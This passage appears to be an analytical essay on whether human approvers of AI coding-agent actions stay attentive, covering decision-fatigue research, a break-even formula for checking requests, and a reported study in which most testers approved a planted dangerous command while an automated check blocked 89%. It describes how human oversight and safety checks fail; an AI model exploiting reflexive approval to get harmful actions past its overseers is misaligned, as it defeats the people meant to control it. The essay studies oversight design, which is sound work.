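Habituation and the expectation that requests are harmless are hard to tell apart because repeated harmless requests strengthen both. News of a mistake could distinguish them. An engineer who had approved requests because she expected no harm would start reading them, while one who had clicked out of habit might intend to read them but click approve first.

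Distraction has the clearest support in the persuasion experiments. Petty, Wells and Brock found in 1976 that it weakened the influence of argument quality, and the usual explanation is that it interrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. A distracted listener thinks of fewer objections to a weak argument and fewer points in favour of a strong one. In principle, a distracted engineer would therefore refuse some good changes too, but the log may show only extra approvals, because an engineer who hasn't taken in a good reason will probably still approve the change to get back to work.

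In a later experiment, distracted people relied more on the feelings a message gave them, but when they had more time to think, distraction no longer weakened the influence of good arguments. A system that held its requests until the engineer finished a task might have a similar effect, though it would delay approvals.

### Tired judges and tired nurses

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is mentally demanding and that later decisions suffer for it. Researchers have looked for this effect in working professionals. The most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and breaks for a snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests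 at the start of each session and nearly none by the end.

Danziger and colleagues speculated that tired judges tend towards the easier decision, which for them was to refuse the request and leave the prisoner in prison. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were almost twice as long. For an engineer, the easier decision is usually to allow a change, since a refusal stops the work and leaves her to find another way. If their explanation is right, tired engineers should therefore tend to approve changes.

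The decline in the judges' favorable rulings has other possible explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and that boards were less likely to release them. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that Danziger and colleagues did not say whether the decline was still as large.

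Glöckner's own explanation does not require fatigue. He simulated a judge who never makes a mistake, hears cases in random order, and avoids starting a case that won't fit into the time left before her break. In the simulation, 36% of cases deserve a favourable ruling, and these take longer, so she tends to put them off. With five minutes left, only 12% of the deserving cases would fit, against 46% of the others. Among the cases she does start at that point, about 13% are deserving (0.36 × 0.12, divided by the sum of 0.36 × 0.12 and 0.64 × 0.46). Her rate of favourable rulings therefore drops sharply just before the break, even though she decides every case correctly.

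The simulated judge began her sessions at about 45% instead of the real judges' 65%. She also needed a rough idea of how long a case would take before she opened it, which Danziger and colleagues say the real judges did not have. Glöckner estimates that this kind of time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points.

The size of the effect is suspicious too. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to almost two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion, the proposed cause, on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, published in Nautilus, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce a pattern this large and that his colleagues should stop citing the finding. His argument doesn't explain the fall, but it is a good reason not to base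 a theory of approvals on this finding.

Better evidence comes from a telephone service in Sweden, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) had a journal accept their analysis plan before they obtained the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate callers as more urgent, since that is the safe answer when a nurse hasn't asked enough questions.

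The study compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just arrived. Between 13:00 and 17:00, both groups took callers from the same queue in nearly random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, and the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. The study also compared calls just before and just after a break, when the calls had come in quick succession.

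| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating (1 = no difference) | Change in urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The ranges in brackets all include the value for no effect, and the estimates around the breaks are in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

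Andersson and colleagues could easily have reported decision fatigue if they had used time of day to measure tiredness. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but different people probably call at midnight.

Other studies of health workers have found signs that fatigue affects decisions. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline for a shift towards cautious choices, and Andersson and colleagues list a rise in urgency ratings since the last break among the field's positive results. Linköping University (2019), where the Swedish team also works, reported that orthopaedic surgeons were less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw late in a shift. A systematic review of 82 healthcare studies found significant effects in 45%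 of the tests. That is more than chance would produce, but few researchers in this field fixed their analysis beforehand, and they could choose among many measures of tiredness and its effects.

The strongest recent result on the other side comes from emergency departments. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) compared each physician's decisions at different levels of cognitive load. For the same kind of patient, physicians admitted 28% more patients to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. Load is how much a person has to deal with at the time, which need not rise with hours worked, so the effect is probably closer to distraction than to tiredness.

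The surgeons, the physicians and perhaps the Scottish nurses became more cautious, as the parole judges were supposed to have done. If strain pushes people towards whichever choice feels safe or easy, a company can partly decide which choice that is for its engineers. For example, if an ignored request expires and the AI system carries on with something else, not answering becomes the easy choice and does little harm.

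Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy. I would accept that for tiredness over a working day, though their nurses had software to guide them through each call and nobody measured how tired they felt. The study doesn't settle much about approvals, because a nurse spends several minutes on each call and hears a new problem each time, while an engineer may get fifty nearly identical approval boxes in an afternoon. Habituation and expectation could easily affect the engineer's decisions.

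### When skipping the check is reasonable

An engineer who is alert and has nothing else to do might still stop reading approval requests, and might be right to do so. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people collect only as much information as is worth the effort and otherwise rely on what they already believed. Holstein and colleagues' formula for when checking is worthwhile applies the same logic to a single request.

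Let *t* be the time a check takes, *r* the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the chance that she spots the harm if she checks, and *H* the harm, measured in hours of lost work. A check prevents *r* × *d* × *H* hours of harm on average, so it pays when

*H* > *t* ÷ (*r* × *d*)

If a check takes 30 seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and she would spot half of the harmful requests, the break-even point is 30 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. The other rows of the table change one or two of these invented numbers.

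| Case | Time to check | Harmful requests | Chance of spotting the harm | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 17 hours |
| More reliable system | 30 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 167 hours |
| Riskier kind of request | 30 seconds | 1 in 50 | 50% | 50 minutes |
| Approver who rarely spots harm | 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 83 hours |
| Query to the database | 5 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 93 hours |

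No one will lose 17 hours to a badly reworded help page, so the engineer can reasonably approve the change without reading it closely. Rebuilding the account histories of several hundred customers could easily take more than 93 hours, which would justify even the five-minute query. On these numbers, an engineer who reads every request equally closely wastes time on most of them. The optimist's argument requires only that she still reads the few that could do great damage.

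Tiredness raises *t* in the formula. If 30 seconds of reading feels as burdensome to her at five o'clock as a full minute did at nine, her break-even point doubles to 33 hours, and she will skip some requests she would have checked in the morning. The formula omits the harm of refusing a safe change by mistake, and including it would raise the break-even point further.

Expected-value calculations can mislead when *r* is a guess, and experience is a poor guide to the rate of rare events. Suppose the engineer has allowed 300 requests and none has caused trouble. If one request in 100 were harmful, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 harmless ones in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Her record therefore suggests a rate below roughly 1 in 100, but it doesn't show that the rate is as low as 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, a 30-second check is worthwhile for any harm above 100 minutes.

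She can also count only the harm she hears about. If half of it surfaces months later in another department, the same 300 requests are compatible with a rate of about 1 in 50. A company that traces the outcomes of all its engineers' approvals can estimate *r* far better than any one engineer can.

The formula also omits a side effect of skipping. Each decision to skip reading a harmless-looking request may be sound, but several hundred of them give an engineer practice at clicking without reading. She may therefore find it hard to stop when a request does deserve her attention.

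### Dangerous commands in a tester study

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several paid plans for its AI programming tool, Claude Code. Instead of asking users to approve actions one by one, new sessions now start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons, which include the results of an experiment on human approvers.

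A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

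Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check did alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the missed commands looked less dangerous. A company that relies on a human approver to catch what its software misses should not assume that the two will make different mistakes.

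Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This is the most direct evidence on premise 4, and it seems to count against the optimist. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts by the time it appeared may simply have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not say how many such testers there were or whether the command's timing was random.

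Even if the fall in refusals is real, the experiment can't show what caused it. Testers would have refused less if they were tired, if they were used to the prompt, or if they had just seen 50 harmless ones. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving some testers a rest just before the dangerous command, changing the look of the prompt for others, and telling a third group that some earlier commands had been harmful.

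I think the figure for the early prompts matters more than the decline. Even then, about five testers in six approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Fatigue within the session can explain at most the drop from 17% to 5%. Habit may account for some of the remaining failures, since professional testers have probably clicked through thousands of prompts elsewhere. Low involvement may also have contributed, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been destroyed. In the break-even formula, checking is never worthwhile when the harm is zero.

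So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often the engineer would catch a danger to her company's customer database. She has more reason to care than the testers did, although harm to customers is less personal to her than a free razor was to the students. But the harmful requests she sees may look routine, unlike the planted commands, and nobody has told her that she is being evaluated.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands during the study. The 89% is incomplete without that figure, because a check that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts, most of which are presumably safe. The testers' 13.6% suggests that danger made a small difference to their answers, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

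### Approvals on people's own projects

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many of them click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the engineer who allowed 97 of 100 requests, the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell how carefully users read the prompts. The planted command is better evidence of that.

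Users' settings are more revealing because they show what people did to avoid being asked. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. The trend was upwards. For these users, the number of approvals stops mattering because one decision, perhaps made in irritation, replaces all the later ones. In the break-even formula, the harm at stake in that decision is all the harm the system might do afterwards.

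The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting on a task. Anthropic describes this as more frequent scrutiny, and the contrast with 3% counts against tiredness as a general explanation, since someone too tired to read a one-line command would be unlikely to read a plan. Plans also arrive less often, so users have less chance to get used to them, and before the work begins, when there is less to interrupt.

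But users may reject plans for reasons that have little to do with scrutiny. A developer can reject a good plan because she wanted another library, or because seeing it made her realise she had forgotten to ask for something. She has preferences about how her own work is done, but none about a command to list the files in a folder. To find out whether people judge plans more carefully than commands, someone would have to plant a bad step in some plans, as the research company did with the commands, and count how many users caught it.

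Anthropic also examined real work, where users' own files and databases were at stake. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had requested the harm and how severe it was, from 0 for something easily undone on the user's own machine to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

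This is closer to the engineer's position than any of the laboratory experiments, and it shows that people can make serious mistakes even when their own project is at risk. The comparison between the two modes is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work or be more experienced. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems tend to flag a session when the automated check blocks something, the auto-mode group will contain many sessions in which the danger had already passed, which by itself would lower its percentage. The figures also don't measure how carefully users read, since a user who checked thoroughly but lacked the knowledge to spot the problem is counted the same as one who never looked.

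Anthropic had a product change to justify, and it designed the study, chose the measures and reported the results. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as the report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), nonetheless accepts its main point about people. He considers confirmation fatigue real and thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not make them safe. He also notes that the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. The tester study would also benefit from independent confirmation.

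Arguments that use human weakness to justify automation have gone wrong before. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) criticizes writers on AI in law for citing the hungry judges finding to answer worries about biased software, although the finding is doubtful. Anthropic has a sounder case because it tested people and software on the same commands, but that test can't show how the software compares with an approver who has a stake in the outcome and gets only a few requests a day.

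Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions personally when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The engineer's merge is such a change. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% success rate the company has just reported for human review, because the break-even formula depends on how often the requests that reach a person are harmful, and an automated check changes that rate.

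Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the check flags nine of those and 1% of the safe ones. About 8% of the 109 or so flagged requests are then harmful. If the engineer spends 30 seconds on each flagged request and catches half of the harmful ones, reading them saves time on average when a mistake would lose her more than 12 minutes. Reading the 9,891 requests that the check lets through saves time only when a mistake would lose her more than about 165 hours. She should read almost everything the check flags, but only those unflagged changes that could cause a disaster, such as the merge.

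The calculation is right only if she spots as many problems among the 109 flagged requests as she would among any other 109. She might do better, since she now gets about one request for every 90 she used to get, and has a reason to be suspicious of each. She might also do worse, because 100 of the 109 are false alarms and she could get used to them too.
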